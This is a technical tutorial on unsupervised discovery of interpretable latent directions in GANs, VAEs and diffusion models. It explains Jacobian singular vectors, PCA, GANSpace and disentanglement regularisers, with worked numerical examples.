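# Finding interpretable directions in generative models without labels, using Jacobians and principal component analysis

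## Latent codes, Jacobians and principal components

A generative model is a neural network that turns random numbers into new data, such as photographs of faces. The vector of these numbers is called the latent code. Codes that are close together usually give similar images, so a person can edit an image by changing its code slightly and running the model again. Most small changes to the code have very little effect or alter many things at once, but a few alter something people have a word for, such as the angle of the head or the age of the face. A direction is a unit vector along which the code moves, and an interpretable direction is one whose effect a person can recognise.

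The obvious way to find such directions uses labels. Someone sorts generated faces into smiling and not smiling, and the difference between the average codes of the two groups is a smile direction. Each further attribute needs its own labels, work that Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) wanted to avoid in *GANSpace*, and the search can only find attributes that somebody thought of beforehand. Two methods need no labels. One differentiates the model to find which small changes of the code change the output most. The other generates many samples and finds the directions along which they vary most. Both return a ranked list of unnamed vectors, and usually a person has to look at the images to say what each vector does.

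Both methods use only a little linear algebra, and they find the same directions in a model without curvature. Knowing how the networks are built helps explain why, and what changes in a real network.

### Generative adversarial networks and W space

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a random code $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than from $G$. Training adjusts $D$ to improve this estimate and $G$ to make $D$ err. In the idealised game, where $G$ and $D$ can be any functions, the only solution is for $G$ to reproduce the distribution of the training data and $D$ to output one half everywhere. Editing uses only the trained generator.

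The code $z$ typically comes from the standard normal distribution $N(0, I)$, so its coordinates are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. This distribution is the same in every direction. As Härkönen and colleagues pointed out, it therefore doesn't indicate which directions are useful, so that information has to come from the network.

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN. Work on directions often uses this model and its successor, StyleGAN2. StyleGAN splits the generator into two networks. An eight-layer mapping network turns $z$, a vector of 512 numbers, into another vector of the same length, $w$. An 18-layer synthesis network builds the image, starting from a fixed block of learned values instead of from $z$. At every layer, a learned affine map of $w$ sets the scale and offset of each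 feature map (one channel of the layer's grid of activations). The space of $w$ vectors is called W space.

The mapping network addresses a geometric problem. Suppose that faces vary in masculinity and hair length, and that the training photographs contain practically no long-haired men. The codes $z$ fill a round cloud with no gap, yet the generator must not produce the missing combination. The map from $z$ to image features therefore has to bend to exclude it, and a straight line in $z$ then traces a curve through the features. As a result, an interpolation between two images can show something halfway that neither image contains. Attributes can also become entangled, so that one direction changes several that people regard as separate. The codes in W space don't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending. Karras and colleagues expected training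 to favour this, because realistic images should be easier to produce from a representation in which the factors vary along straight lines. However, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape from the Manifold*, measured W space in StyleGAN2 and found it still warped.

Because $w$ enters each layer separately, an editor can also change it at only some layers. When Karras and colleagues copied one face's $w$ into the coarsest layers of another (grids of 4×4 and 8×8), the second face took on the first's pose, face shape and eyeglasses but kept its own colours. Copying at the fine layers, from 64×64 upward, transferred mainly the colour scheme and small texture. The synthesis network also receives fresh noise at each layer, which determines details that $w$ does not, such as where individual hairs fall.

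### Diffusion models and h-space

A diffusion model arrives at its image gradually. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this older idea could give images of high quality. Preparing the training data consists of spoiling it. A clean image $x_0$ receives Gaussian noise in $T$ small steps, and after $t$ of them it has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, I),$$

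where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost one to almost zero. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, on a schedule that leaves less than one per cent of the original amplitude at the end. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ then receives $x_t$ and the step number, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and the noise that actually went in. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, since one can solve the equation above for $x_0$.

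To generate an image, the model reverses this process. It starts from pure noise $x_T$, estimates the noise, removes a little of it, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats until it reaches $x_0$. Ho and colleagues saw the large-scale features of the image appear first and the details last. A common variant, DDIM, leaves out the fresh noise, so $x_T$ alone determines the image and can serve as the latent code. This code is unwieldy because it has 196,608 numbers for a 256×256 colour image, compared with 512 in StyleGAN.

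The denoising network contains a smaller space in which to look for directions. In most of this work the network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages while adding channels, then expands it to full size again. Skip connections carry information directly from each shrinking stage to the expanding stage of the same size. The narrowest layer, in the middle, is the bottleneck. *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) proposed editing images through the activations there, named the space of these activations h-space, and reported that it is homogeneous, linear, robust and consistent across timesteps. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) explained that, in practice, one offset has the same effect on different samples, a longer offset has a stronger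 effect, and the sum of two offsets produces both changes. The face model in that paper has 512 channels on an 8×8 grid at the bottleneck, or 32,768 numbers, at each timestep.

A point in h-space is not a complete latent code, because the network recomputes the bottleneck activations from $x_t$ at every step and the skip connections carry information around them. Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated portraits while holding all the random noise fixed. This exchanged high-level content such as gender between the portraits, but not the backgrounds.

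GANs were the leading image generators until about 2021, when Dhariwal and Nichol published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. *Deep generative models as the probability transformation functions* (2025) describes that paper as a turning point. The newer generators in *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) use flow matching, in which a network learns to carry noise to data along the straight mixture $(1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1$ of a clean sample $z_0$ and noise $z_1$. They also replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of blocks that all work on the same sequence of image patches. This stack has no single narrowest layer, so it has no exact counterpart to h-space. U-Nets are still in use, however. In August 2026, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* used h-space to represent painters' styles, and different artists' clusters remained separate at every noise level the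 paper showed.

These differences hardly matter for the linear algebra, because each model is a differentiable function that turns a simple distribution of random vectors into a complicated one.

### The Jacobian and its singular vectors

Let $f$ be any stretch of such a model, with $n$ input numbers and $m$ output numbers. It might run from $z$ to the finished image, from $z$ to $w$, or from the bottleneck to the noise estimate. The Jacobian of $f$ at a point $z$ is the $m \times n$ matrix of partial derivatives, $J_{ij} = \partial f_i / \partial z_j$. For a small step $\delta$,

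$$f(z + \delta) \approx f(z) + J\delta .$$

Column $j$ of $J$ describes how the output changes when input $j$ alone increases slightly. If $f$ is nonlinear, $J$ depends on the point where it is computed.

Single columns are rarely informative, because the coordinate axes of a round cloud are as arbitrary as any other set of axes. A better question is which step of unit length changes the output most, and the singular value decomposition answers it. Any matrix factors as

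$$J = U \Sigma V^\top .$$

The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are the right singular vectors, perpendicular unit vectors in the input space. The columns $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $U$ are the left singular vectors, perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. For each pair, $J v_i = \sigma_i u_i$, so a small step along $v_i$ moves the output along $u_i$, stretched by a factor of $\sigma_i$. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the left singular vectors as the directions that the Jacobian writes and the right singular vectors as the directions that the model reads.

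$J$ maps a small ball of latent steps to an ellipsoid whose longest axis lies along $u_1$. Among all unit steps, $v_1$ moves the output farthest, $v_2$ moves it farthest among those perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on. The first few of these directions are the dominant axes. A step $\delta$ moves the output by a squared length of $\|J\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top J^\top J \delta$, so the matrix $J^\top J$, called the pullback metric, defines the distance between nearby codes as the distance between their outputs.

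For a random unit vector in $n$ dimensions, the expected squared movement of the output is the average of the squared singular values, $(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2)/n$, compared with $\sigma_1^2$ for $v_1$. (If the output has fewer dimensions than the input, zeros fill the rest of the list.) When a few singular values are large and hundreds are close to zero, the average is much smaller than $\sigma_1^2$. Recent generators fit this pattern. *JIVE* (2026) found that the singular values decay rapidly in two distilled models, which imitate a slower diffusion model in fewer steps. Random perturbations generally failed to change the final image meaningfully.

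The algebra does not fix the sign of a singular vector, so a step forward along an "age" axis could make a face either older or younger. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors within the plane they span is equally valid. If the values are nearly equal, the individual vectors are still defined, but a small change in the model or the starting point can mix them.

### Principal components and the covariance identity

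Principal component analysis, or PCA, begins with a cloud of samples instead of a derivative. Given vectors $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}$ with mean $\mu$, it computes their covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(y^{(k)} - \mu\right)\left(y^{(k)} - \mu\right)^\top .$$

The variance of the samples along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top C u$, where $C$ is their covariance matrix. The first principal component is the $u$ that maximizes this variance, and each later component maximizes it among the vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These components are the eigenvectors of $C$, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. The codes $z$ have covariance $I$, so their variance is the same in every direction and PCA cannot distinguish between directions. We therefore have to apply PCA to samples whose distribution the network has already changed, such as the vectors $w$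 or the activations of a layer.

Now send $z \sim N(0, I)$ through a map that is nearly linear, $f(z) \approx b + Jz$, with the same $J$ everywhere. The mean output is $b$, and the covariance is

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[Jz\,z^\top J^\top\right] = J\,\mathbb{E}\left[z z^\top\right] J^\top = J J^\top ,$$

because $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ is the identity. Putting in the singular value decomposition gives $JJ^\top = U\,\Sigma\Sigma^\top U^\top$. The principal components of the outputs are thus the left singular vectors $u_i$, with variances $\sigma_i^2$. The latent moves that cause them are the right singular vectors $v_i$, since $Jv_i = \sigma_i u_i$. For a linear generator the two methods are one method. PCA does see less, however. It works from the outputs alone and yields only the $u_i$, so anyone who wants the matching move in $z$ must go back through the Jacobian or fit a regression from codes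 to outputs.

Networks bend, but a small enough patch of a smooth surface looks flat, and Choi and colleagues turned that observation into a proposition. They take $f$ to be the mapping network, fix a code $z_b$ with $w_b = f(z_b)$, and consider samples

$$w' = w_b + c\,J\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, I),$$

for a small number $c$, where $J$ is the Jacobian at $z_b$. The covariance of these samples is $c^2 JJ^\top$. Their variance along a unit vector $u$ is $c^2\|J^\top u\|^2$, and the vector that maximises it is the first left singular vector of $J$. Repeating the argument among perpendicular vectors gives the second, the third and the rest. PCA on samples near one point therefore returns the left singular vectors of the Jacobian at that point, in the same order, and $c$ only rescales the variances.

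The statement is exact because the samples come from the linear approximation of $f$. For $f$ itself, it is approximate in general and becomes more accurate as $c$ approaches zero. Mapping networks commonly use ReLU or leaky-ReLU activations, which make $f$ piecewise affine, so the space of codes divides into regions and $J$ is constant within each one. The linear approximation is therefore exact as long as the samples stay within one region.

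The choice between left and right singular vectors depends on whether the edit is made to the function's output or its input. Choi and colleagues edit $w$, the output of their $f$, so they can use the left singular vectors directly as directions in W space. Haas and colleagues edit the bottleneck activations, which are the input to the function they differentiate, so they use the right singular vectors.

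### A curved example in numbers

Two dimensions are enough to show what curvature does. Let

$$f(z_1, z_2) = (3z_1,\; z_2 + z_1^2), \qquad z \sim N(0, I).$$

The outputs form a crescent, scattered around a parabola. Their first coordinate has variance 9. The second has variance $1 + 2 = 3$, since the square of a standard normal variable has variance 2. The covariance between the two is $3\,\mathbb{E}[z_1^3] = 0$. So the covariance matrix over all samples is $\mathrm{diag}(9, 3)$, and the principal axes from PCA are the coordinate axes, with the horizontal one first.

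The Jacobian and its two products at $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$ are

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 \\ 6 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 13 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading eigenvector of $JJ^\top$, which is $u_1$, tilts about 36 degrees from the horizontal. The leading eigenvector of $J^\top J$, which is $v_1$, tilts about 9 degrees. Other starting points give other answers:

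| Where | Leading output direction | Leading input direction | Stretch along the two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = -1$ | −36° | −9° | 3.65 and 0.82 |
| $z_1 = 0$ | 0° | 0° | 3 and 1 |
| $z_1 = 1$ | 36° | 9° | 3.65 and 0.82 |
| $z_1 = 2$ | 54° | 9° | 5.06 and 0.59 |
| PCA over all samples | 0° | not available | 3 and 1.73 (standard deviations) |

The upward tilt on the right of the crescent and the downward tilt on the left cancel in the pooled covariance, so PCA gives a level axis that fits neither side. The pooled covariance differs from the mean of $JJ^\top$ over all codes, which is $\mathrm{diag}(9, 5)$ and overstates the vertical variance. Because PCA averages over samples, it gives a global direction, one vector that an editor applies to every sample, while a Jacobian gives a local direction, computed at one sample.

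The choice of direction matters for editing. The code $(1, 0)$ produces the output $(3, 1)$. Moving three units along the PCA axis leads to $(6, 1)$, and the only code that gives this output is $(2, -3)$, whose second coordinate is three standard deviations from the mean. Random sampling would almost never produce it. Moving three units along the local direction leads to roughly $(5.4, 2.8)$, whose code is about $(1.8, -0.5)$, a typical draw. But the local direction is also a straight line, so its advantage holds only near the point where it was computed. After six units it has also left the populated part of the crescent, with a second code coordinate of about −2.4.

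### Finding singular vectors without storing the matrix

The Jacobian in W space is easy to compute. It has 512 rows and 512 columns, and Choi and colleagues computed and decomposed one in about 0.05 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The Jacobian at the bottleneck of a diffusion model can be much larger. In the face model of Haas and colleagues, the Jacobian from the bottleneck to the noise estimate has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns. For one image at one timestep, that is about 6.4 billion entries, or about 26 gigabytes at four bytes each.

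Nobody needs all those entries to find the few leading singular vectors. It is enough to be able to multiply the matrix by a vector, and automatic differentiation, the machinery that also trains neural networks, does this in both directions:

- A Jacobian-vector product computes $Jv$, the output change that a small input step $v$ causes. The derivative runs forward alongside the ordinary computation.
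- A vector-Jacobian product computes $J^\top u$, which carries an output direction $u$ back to the input. The derivative runs backward, as it does in training.

According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, either product takes about three times the arithmetic of running the function once. Memory use grows with the network's depth for the backward product but not for the forward one. A forward product with a vector that is 1 in one entry and 0 elsewhere gives one column of $J$, so building the whole bottleneck Jacobian this way would take 32,768 forward products.

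Power iteration needs far fewer. It starts with a random vector $v$, computes $Jv$ and then $J^\top(Jv)$, rescales the result to unit length, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, so the part along $v_1$ outgrows the others and soon dominates. In the curved example at $z_1 = 1$, $v_1$ points at 9.2 degrees. Suppose we start far from it, at $(0, 1)$, which points at 90 degrees. The first round gives a vector proportional to $(2, 1)$, at 26.6 degrees. The second gives $(28, 5)$, at 10.1 degrees, and the third $(374, 61)$, at 9.3 degrees. The error shrinks by a factor of about 20 per round, which is the ratio $\sigma_1^2/\sigma_2^2$ at that point. When the top two singular values are close together, this ratio is near one and the method converges slowly.

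To get several directions at once, Haas and colleagues iterate a block of $k$ vectors and make them perpendicular again in every round, because otherwise they would all converge to $v_1$. They obtain $Jv$ as the derivative of $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, h_t + av)$ with respect to the scalar $a$ at $a = 0$. They then hold $Jv$ fixed, take its inner product with the network's output and differentiate with respect to $h_t$, which gives $J^\top Jv$ without storing the full matrix in memory. If the block is too large for memory, a sequential version finds the vectors in small batches and keeps each new batch perpendicular to those already found.

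The same two products also work on much longer computations, including an entire generation run from initial noise to finished image. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) treated the whole run of a flow-matching model as one function and approximated the leading right singular vectors of its Jacobian with a randomised method related to power iteration. The model generates CIFAR-10 images, which are tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. Moving the initial noise along the first few vectors changed the shape of an airplane, or the front and side of a car, but both remained recognisable. These descriptions come from a person looking at the pictures, since the calculation returned only vectors and singular values.

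## Following the generator's Jacobian: the GANs of Ramesh, Choi and LeCun

In *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (2019, first posted in December 2018), Ramesh, Choi and LeCun applied this linear algebra to whole GAN generators, from the latent code to the finished image. They wanted a disentangled generator, in which each coordinate of the code controls one attribute, such as hair length. They split this goal into two requirements, independence (different coordinates change the image in distinct ways) and interpretability (each change corresponds to a single attribute). The singular vectors guarantee independence near any given code, but the researchers had to judge interpretability by looking at the images.

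### Orthogonal changes around one code

The leading right singular vector $v_1$ of the generator's Jacobian $J$ is the unit step that changes the image most. A unit step $a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots$ produces a squared change of $a_1^2\sigma_1^2 + a_2^2\sigma_2^2 + \dots$. Since the squares of the coefficients sum to one, this is a weighted average of the squared singular values, which is largest when all the weight is on $\sigma_1^2$.

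The changes in the image are also perpendicular to each other, since each $v_i$ moves the image along its own left singular vector. Most sets of perpendicular steps don't have this property. In the curved example above, at $z_1 = 1$, steps along the two coordinate axes change the output by $(3, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose inner product is 2, not 0. "Perpendicular" here refers to the whole list of pixel values, so two perpendicular changes can still affect the same part of a face.

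Ramesh and colleagues used the singular vectors as coordinates around a fixed code. For a face from a GAN trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, moving along the first two vectors changed the hair length and the direction of the face. The third shortened the fringe, the fourth and fifth changed the background colour, and the sixth and seventh changed the hair colour.

### Tracing a path

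These coordinates are only valid for small steps. To go further, Ramesh and colleagues recomputed the vectors as they moved. Their algorithm starts from a code and a chosen rank $k$, and repeats five operations:

1. Compute $J^\top J$ at the current code and find its eigenvectors, which are the right singular vectors of $J$.
2. Take the $k$-th one.
3. If it points against the previous direction, reverse it. The algebra leaves the sign open, so without this check the path could double back.
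4. Blend it with the previous direction, giving the old one weight $\rho$ and the new one weight $1-\rho$.
5. Move the code a small distance along the result.

Two of the three experiments used $\rho = 0.99$, so each new vector contributed one per cent to the direction, and the path took about a hundred steps to respond to a change. The matrix $J^\top J$ is fairly small because its size depends on the size of the code, not the image. In the largest experiment it was 256 by 256.

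Keeping the rank fixed is a weakness because the $k$-th and next singular values can cross along the path. The $k$-th vector then suddenly becomes the one that used to rank below it. The sign check can't detect this because the two vectors are perpendicular, and the smoothing only makes the turn more gradual.

### What changed along the paths

The first test used dSprites, a set of small pictures, each showing a white square, ellipse or heart on black. The pictures differ in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The GAN had only three latent dimensions for these five properties, so it could not give each property its own dimension. Along the leading path, a square shrank, turned into a heart, grew again and then began to rotate. Only one or two properties changed at a time, but which ones changed varied along the path.

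In a GAN trained on LSUN's bedroom photographs, the leading path smoothly varied the camera angle and preserved the content of the room. The published sequence covers a fairly small region of the latent space. Its 180 steps of 0.015 move the code at most 2.7 units, and a typical code lies about 16 units from the origin.

The CelebA faces gave the most informative result. Ramesh and colleagues followed the leading path from four faces and then several paths from a fifth:

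| Starting face | Path | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | leading | angle of the head |
| 2 | leading | gender |
| 3 | leading | hair length |
| 4 | leading | hair colour |
| 5 | leading | angle of the head |
| 5 | second | gender |
| 5 | third | age |
| 5 | fifth | hair colour and facial hair |

Ramesh, Choi and LeCun write that the link between a vector's rank and the attribute it changes is "not consistent throughout latent space". This makes sense because the rank depends on how strongly the pixels change, which depends on the picture. For example, lengthening dark hair changes more pixels against a pale background than against a dark one. An editor therefore can't assume that the leading vector for one face will change the same attribute in the next.

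The evidence that the paths are interpretable is a handful of examples that the researchers described by eye. They did not count how often a path from a random code changes one recognisable attribute.

### Training the axes into place

Ramesh and colleagues then tried to give the singular vector of each rank the same meaning at every code, by training a GAN whose leading singular vectors line up with the first coordinates of the code. To measure alignment, they squared the entries of each singular vector and averaged them over many codes. If the average for the $k$-th vector is close to one in a single coordinate, the vector points along that coordinate at almost every code. An ordinary GAN showed little such alignment, even with only 16 latent coordinates.

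Their regularizer, an extra term in the generator's training loss, estimates $v_1$ by power iteration and adds the squares of its entries, except the first, which it subtracts. Since the squares sum to one, the result is $1 - 2a^2$, where $a$ is the first entry. This is 1 when $v_1$ is perpendicular to the first axis and −1 when $v_1$ lies along it.

Doing this for several vectors would normally mean finding them in sequence, because each has to be perpendicular to those before it. If $v_1$ already lies along the first axis, however, a vector is perpendicular to it when its first entry is zero. Ramesh and colleagues used this to estimate all $k$ vectors at once. But $v_1$ does not lie along the first axis at the start of training, and the first version of the regularizer failed to align it. The regularizer worked once they gave the earlier vectors more weight, with weights running from 8/36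 down to 1/36 for eight vectors.

On dSprites, the regularized GAN scored 92.3 out of 100 on a standard test of disentanglement, in which a linear classifier has to identify which property pairs of pictures share from the differences between their codes. InfoGAN, an earlier method for GANs, scored 73.5, and the $\beta$-VAE, which isn't a GAN, scored 99.2. Plain PCA scored 84.9, so a high score doesn't require a model that can generate good pictures. The GAN needed a separately trained encoder to turn pictures back into codes, and errors in that encoder may have lowered its score.

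The results on faces were mixed. The best configuration, with 128 coordinates and a penalty on 32 vectors, gave 19 coordinates that the researchers could describe. Eight of the 19 descriptions name more than one attribute, such as "gender, bangs, and smiling". In another configuration, three neighbouring coordinates all changed how dark the hair was, and the next three all involved smiling. Ramesh and colleagues attributed this overlap to imperfect alignment. However, the best configuration had no clearly aligned set of vectors either.

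They also noticed that several singular vectors of the $\beta$-VAE lined up with its coordinates without any regularizer, but even these coordinates did not each reliably control a single attribute.

### Why variational autoencoders align by accident

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a code and adds noise, and a decoder, which turns the noisy code back into an image. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps each image's distribution of codes close to $N(0, I)$. A $\beta$-VAE multiplies this penalty by a number $\beta$, usually greater than one. The noise normally has a diagonal covariance matrix, so it is independent in each coordinate, which reduces the computation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, showed that the diagonal covariance produces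 the alignment.

Let $c_j$ be column $j$ of the decoder's Jacobian and $s_j^2$ the variance of the noise in coordinate $j$. For small noise, the reconstruction error it causes is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2 = \sum_j s_j^2\,\|c_j\|^2 .$$

The decoder's error would be lowest with no noise, but the penalty contains the term $-\log s_j^2$, which grows as the variance $s_j^2$ shrinks. Holding the penalty constant fixes the product of the variances. The error is then smallest when $s_j^2\|c_j\|^2$ is the same for every coordinate, so coordinates with a larger effect get less noise. The remaining error grows with the product of the column lengths.

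If we rotate the latent space and the decoder compensates, the lengths of the columns of $J$ change, but the volume they span does not. For a given volume, the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. Then $J^\top J$ is diagonal and, if the singular values differ, the right singular vectors are the coordinate axes.

In Rolínek and colleagues' example, a decoder has the columns $(4, -3, 5)$ and $(1, 1, -1)$, with squared lengths of 50 and 3. If the product of the two variances is one, the lowest possible error for these columns is $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3} \approx 24.5$. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the error to 52.4. Rotating it by about five degrees instead would make the columns perpendicular and lower the error to 23.2, the minimum over all rotations.

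To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues let the noise have any covariance matrix. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score of the $\beta$-VAE fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on a scale from zero to one, and its decoder's singular vectors were almost as far from the axes as those of a random decoder. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) replaced the diagonal noise with a more flexible distribution and left the rest of the model unchanged. One standard disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of simple rendered scenes, though the original model's scores on 3DShapes varied widely between runs.

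The VAE thus does something like PCA around each image and separates factors by how much they change the reconstruction. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) points out that moving a sprite typically changes more pixels than resizing it, so the VAE can separate these two factors. If two factors changed the image equally, any rotation of their axes would work equally well.

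### Penalties on the generator's derivatives

GANs have no encoder noise, so they need some other pressure toward alignment. Two later penalties apply it without estimating singular vectors.

In *The Hessian Penalty*, Peebles and colleagues (2020) penalised the mixed second derivatives $\partial^2 G/\partial z_i \partial z_j$. If such a derivative is zero, the effect of changing $z_i$ doesn't depend on $z_j$. Computing all of them would be slow, so they drew random vectors $v$ with entries of $\pm 1$ and measured how much $G(z+\epsilon v) - 2G(z) + G(z-\epsilon v)$ varied between them. Two random vectors per update were usually enough.

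Ramesh, Choi and LeCun fine-tuned a GAN with 12 latent coordinates on a mixture of shoe photographs and edge drawings. One coordinate then switched the output between drawing and photograph as it crossed zero. On rendered scenes with four factors of variation, six of the 12 coordinates lost nearly all their effect, which is useful when nobody knows the number of factors in advance. But with two objects in the scene, one coordinate controlled both objects' colours, although these vary independently in the data. Image quality also often fell. On the shoes, the Fréchet inception distance was 17.3, compared with 10.8 after equally long training without the penalty (lower is better).

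In *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021) penalised the inner products between the Jacobian's columns at several layers. On dSprites, their GAN separated all five properties and left its sixth coordinate inactive, while the Hessian Penalty mixed rotation with position and size with shape. Their penalty reduced image quality somewhat on most of the datasets.

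A generator can satisfy either penalty without satisfying the other. A linear generator's second derivatives are all zero, so its Hessian Penalty is zero even if two columns of its Jacobian nearly coincide. Conversely, the polar map $(r, \theta) \mapsto (r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$ has perpendicular Jacobian columns everywhere, but its mixed second derivative is $(-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$, which has length one. Wei and colleagues argued that their penalty indirectly suppresses mixed second derivatives, and *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) describes the Hessian Penalty as implicitly encouraging orthogonality. Both effects may occur as tendencies in trained networks.

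StyleGAN2's training includes a related term that, according to Wei and colleagues, implicitly pushes the Jacobian's columns to be perpendicular and equally long. If it fully succeeded, all the singular values would be equal, and no direction would change the image more than any other.

Training with a penalty changes the generator. If the training works, each coordinate is a global direction, and editing requires no derivatives. Tracing a path does not change the generator or its image quality, and it works on a model someone else trained, but it requires computing new singular vectors at every step. Both penalties also have a version for trained models, which freezes the generator and searches for perpendicular directions that minimise the penalty. In BigGAN, a large generator trained on many classes of photograph, both versions found directions that rotated golden retrievers or zoomed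 in on them. Peebles and colleagues noted that extreme zooms could substantially change the background.

### When alignment separates the factors

In *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024, revised April 2026), Allen defines disentanglement as the distribution of generated data splitting into independent one-dimensional factors, one for each latent coordinate. For a smooth generator that never maps two codes to the same output, and whose latent coordinates are independent, this happens exactly when two conditions hold almost everywhere. The right singular vectors of the Jacobian must be the coordinate axes, and each singular value must depend only on its own coordinate. The polar map is aligned, so it meets the first condition, but it fails the second because the stretch along $\theta$ is $r$. Ramesh and colleagues' regularizer addresses only the first condition.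 According to Allen, the diagonal noise of a VAE encourages both, but only on average over the noisy codes.

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon and colleagues proved that perpendicular columns are enough to recover the true factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each, under some further assumptions. The main one is that every combination of factor values can occur. They illustrate this with the position of a ball on a field. Cartesian and polar coordinates both have perpendicular columns, but on a rectangular field the possible distances depend on the angle, so only the Cartesian coordinates can vary independently. In experiments with artificial data, a penalty on non-perpendicular columns greatly improved the recovery of the factors. That data was constructed to meet the assumptions, but photographs may not meet them, as in the earlier example of a collection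 without long-haired men.

Alignment can also have a drawback. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) proves that, under similar conditions, the best decoder for a VAE with diagonal noise has a nearly diagonal pullback metric, and describes this as a severe restriction on the decoder.

Even a well-aligned axis can mix attributes. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, analysed a simplified VAE that has to represent distinct classes of data. Diagonal noise favours boundaries between classes that run parallel to the axes. In two dimensions, a boundary at 45 degrees adds up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35$ to the loss. But storing the class on a coordinate that already carries a continuous property can give a lower loss than using a new coordinate. Moving along that coordinate then changes both the class and the property,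 even though the axes are perpendicular.

Colour is a more favourable case. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) found that several families of VAEs trained on natural images share a colour subspace, whose axes correspond to brightness and two pairs of opponent colours. One would predict these axes from the statistics of natural images, in which brightness and the two colour contrasts are uncorrelated.

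## PCA on sampled latent codes: GANSpace

The singular vectors that Ramesh, Choi and LeCun computed are specific to one latent code, and the attribute that the vector of a given rank controls changes from face to face. In 2020 Härkönen and colleagues looked for directions that an editor could compute once and apply to every image. Their method, GANSpace, draws many samples from a trained generator and runs PCA on them. It needs no labels, derivatives or further training.

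### From samples to edits

For StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a million codes $z$ from $N(0, I)$.
2. Send each code through the mapping network to get its vector $w$.
3. Compute the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their principal components $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_{511}$, in order of decreasing variance. The numbering starts at 0, so component 1 is the second.
4. To edit an image with vector $w$, choose a component and a distance $a$, and run the synthesis network on $w' = w + a\,p_k$.

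The calculation takes about two minutes on a fairly powerful desktop computer. The first three steps stop at the mapping network and involve no images, so the ranking reflects how much $w$ varies along each component. A component with a large variance in $w$ could still have a modest effect on the image.

### Why BigGAN needs an extra step

BigGAN has no mapping network to reshape its latent codes $z$, so PCA on them would find no useful directions. Härkönen and colleagues therefore ran PCA on the activations $y$ of the first linear layer, the earliest point where some directions vary more than others. Moving $y$ along one of the resulting directions isn't enough to edit an image, because BigGAN also feeds $z$ directly into its later layers, which would still receive the old code. Each direction has to be converted into a direction in $z$ so that an edit changes the input to every layer together.

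Least squares provides that move. For a sampled code $z^{(j)}$ with activations $y^{(j)}$, the coordinate along component $k$ is $x_k^{(j)} = p_k^\top (y^{(j)} - \mu)$. The matching latent direction $q_k$ is the vector that minimises

$$\sum_j \left\| q_k\, x_k^{(j)} - z^{(j)} \right\|^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q_k = \frac{\sum_j x_k^{(j)} z^{(j)}}{\sum_j \big(x_k^{(j)}\big)^2}.$$

So $q_k$ is a weighted sum of the codes. Each code's weight has the same sign as its coordinate and grows with the coordinate's magnitude.

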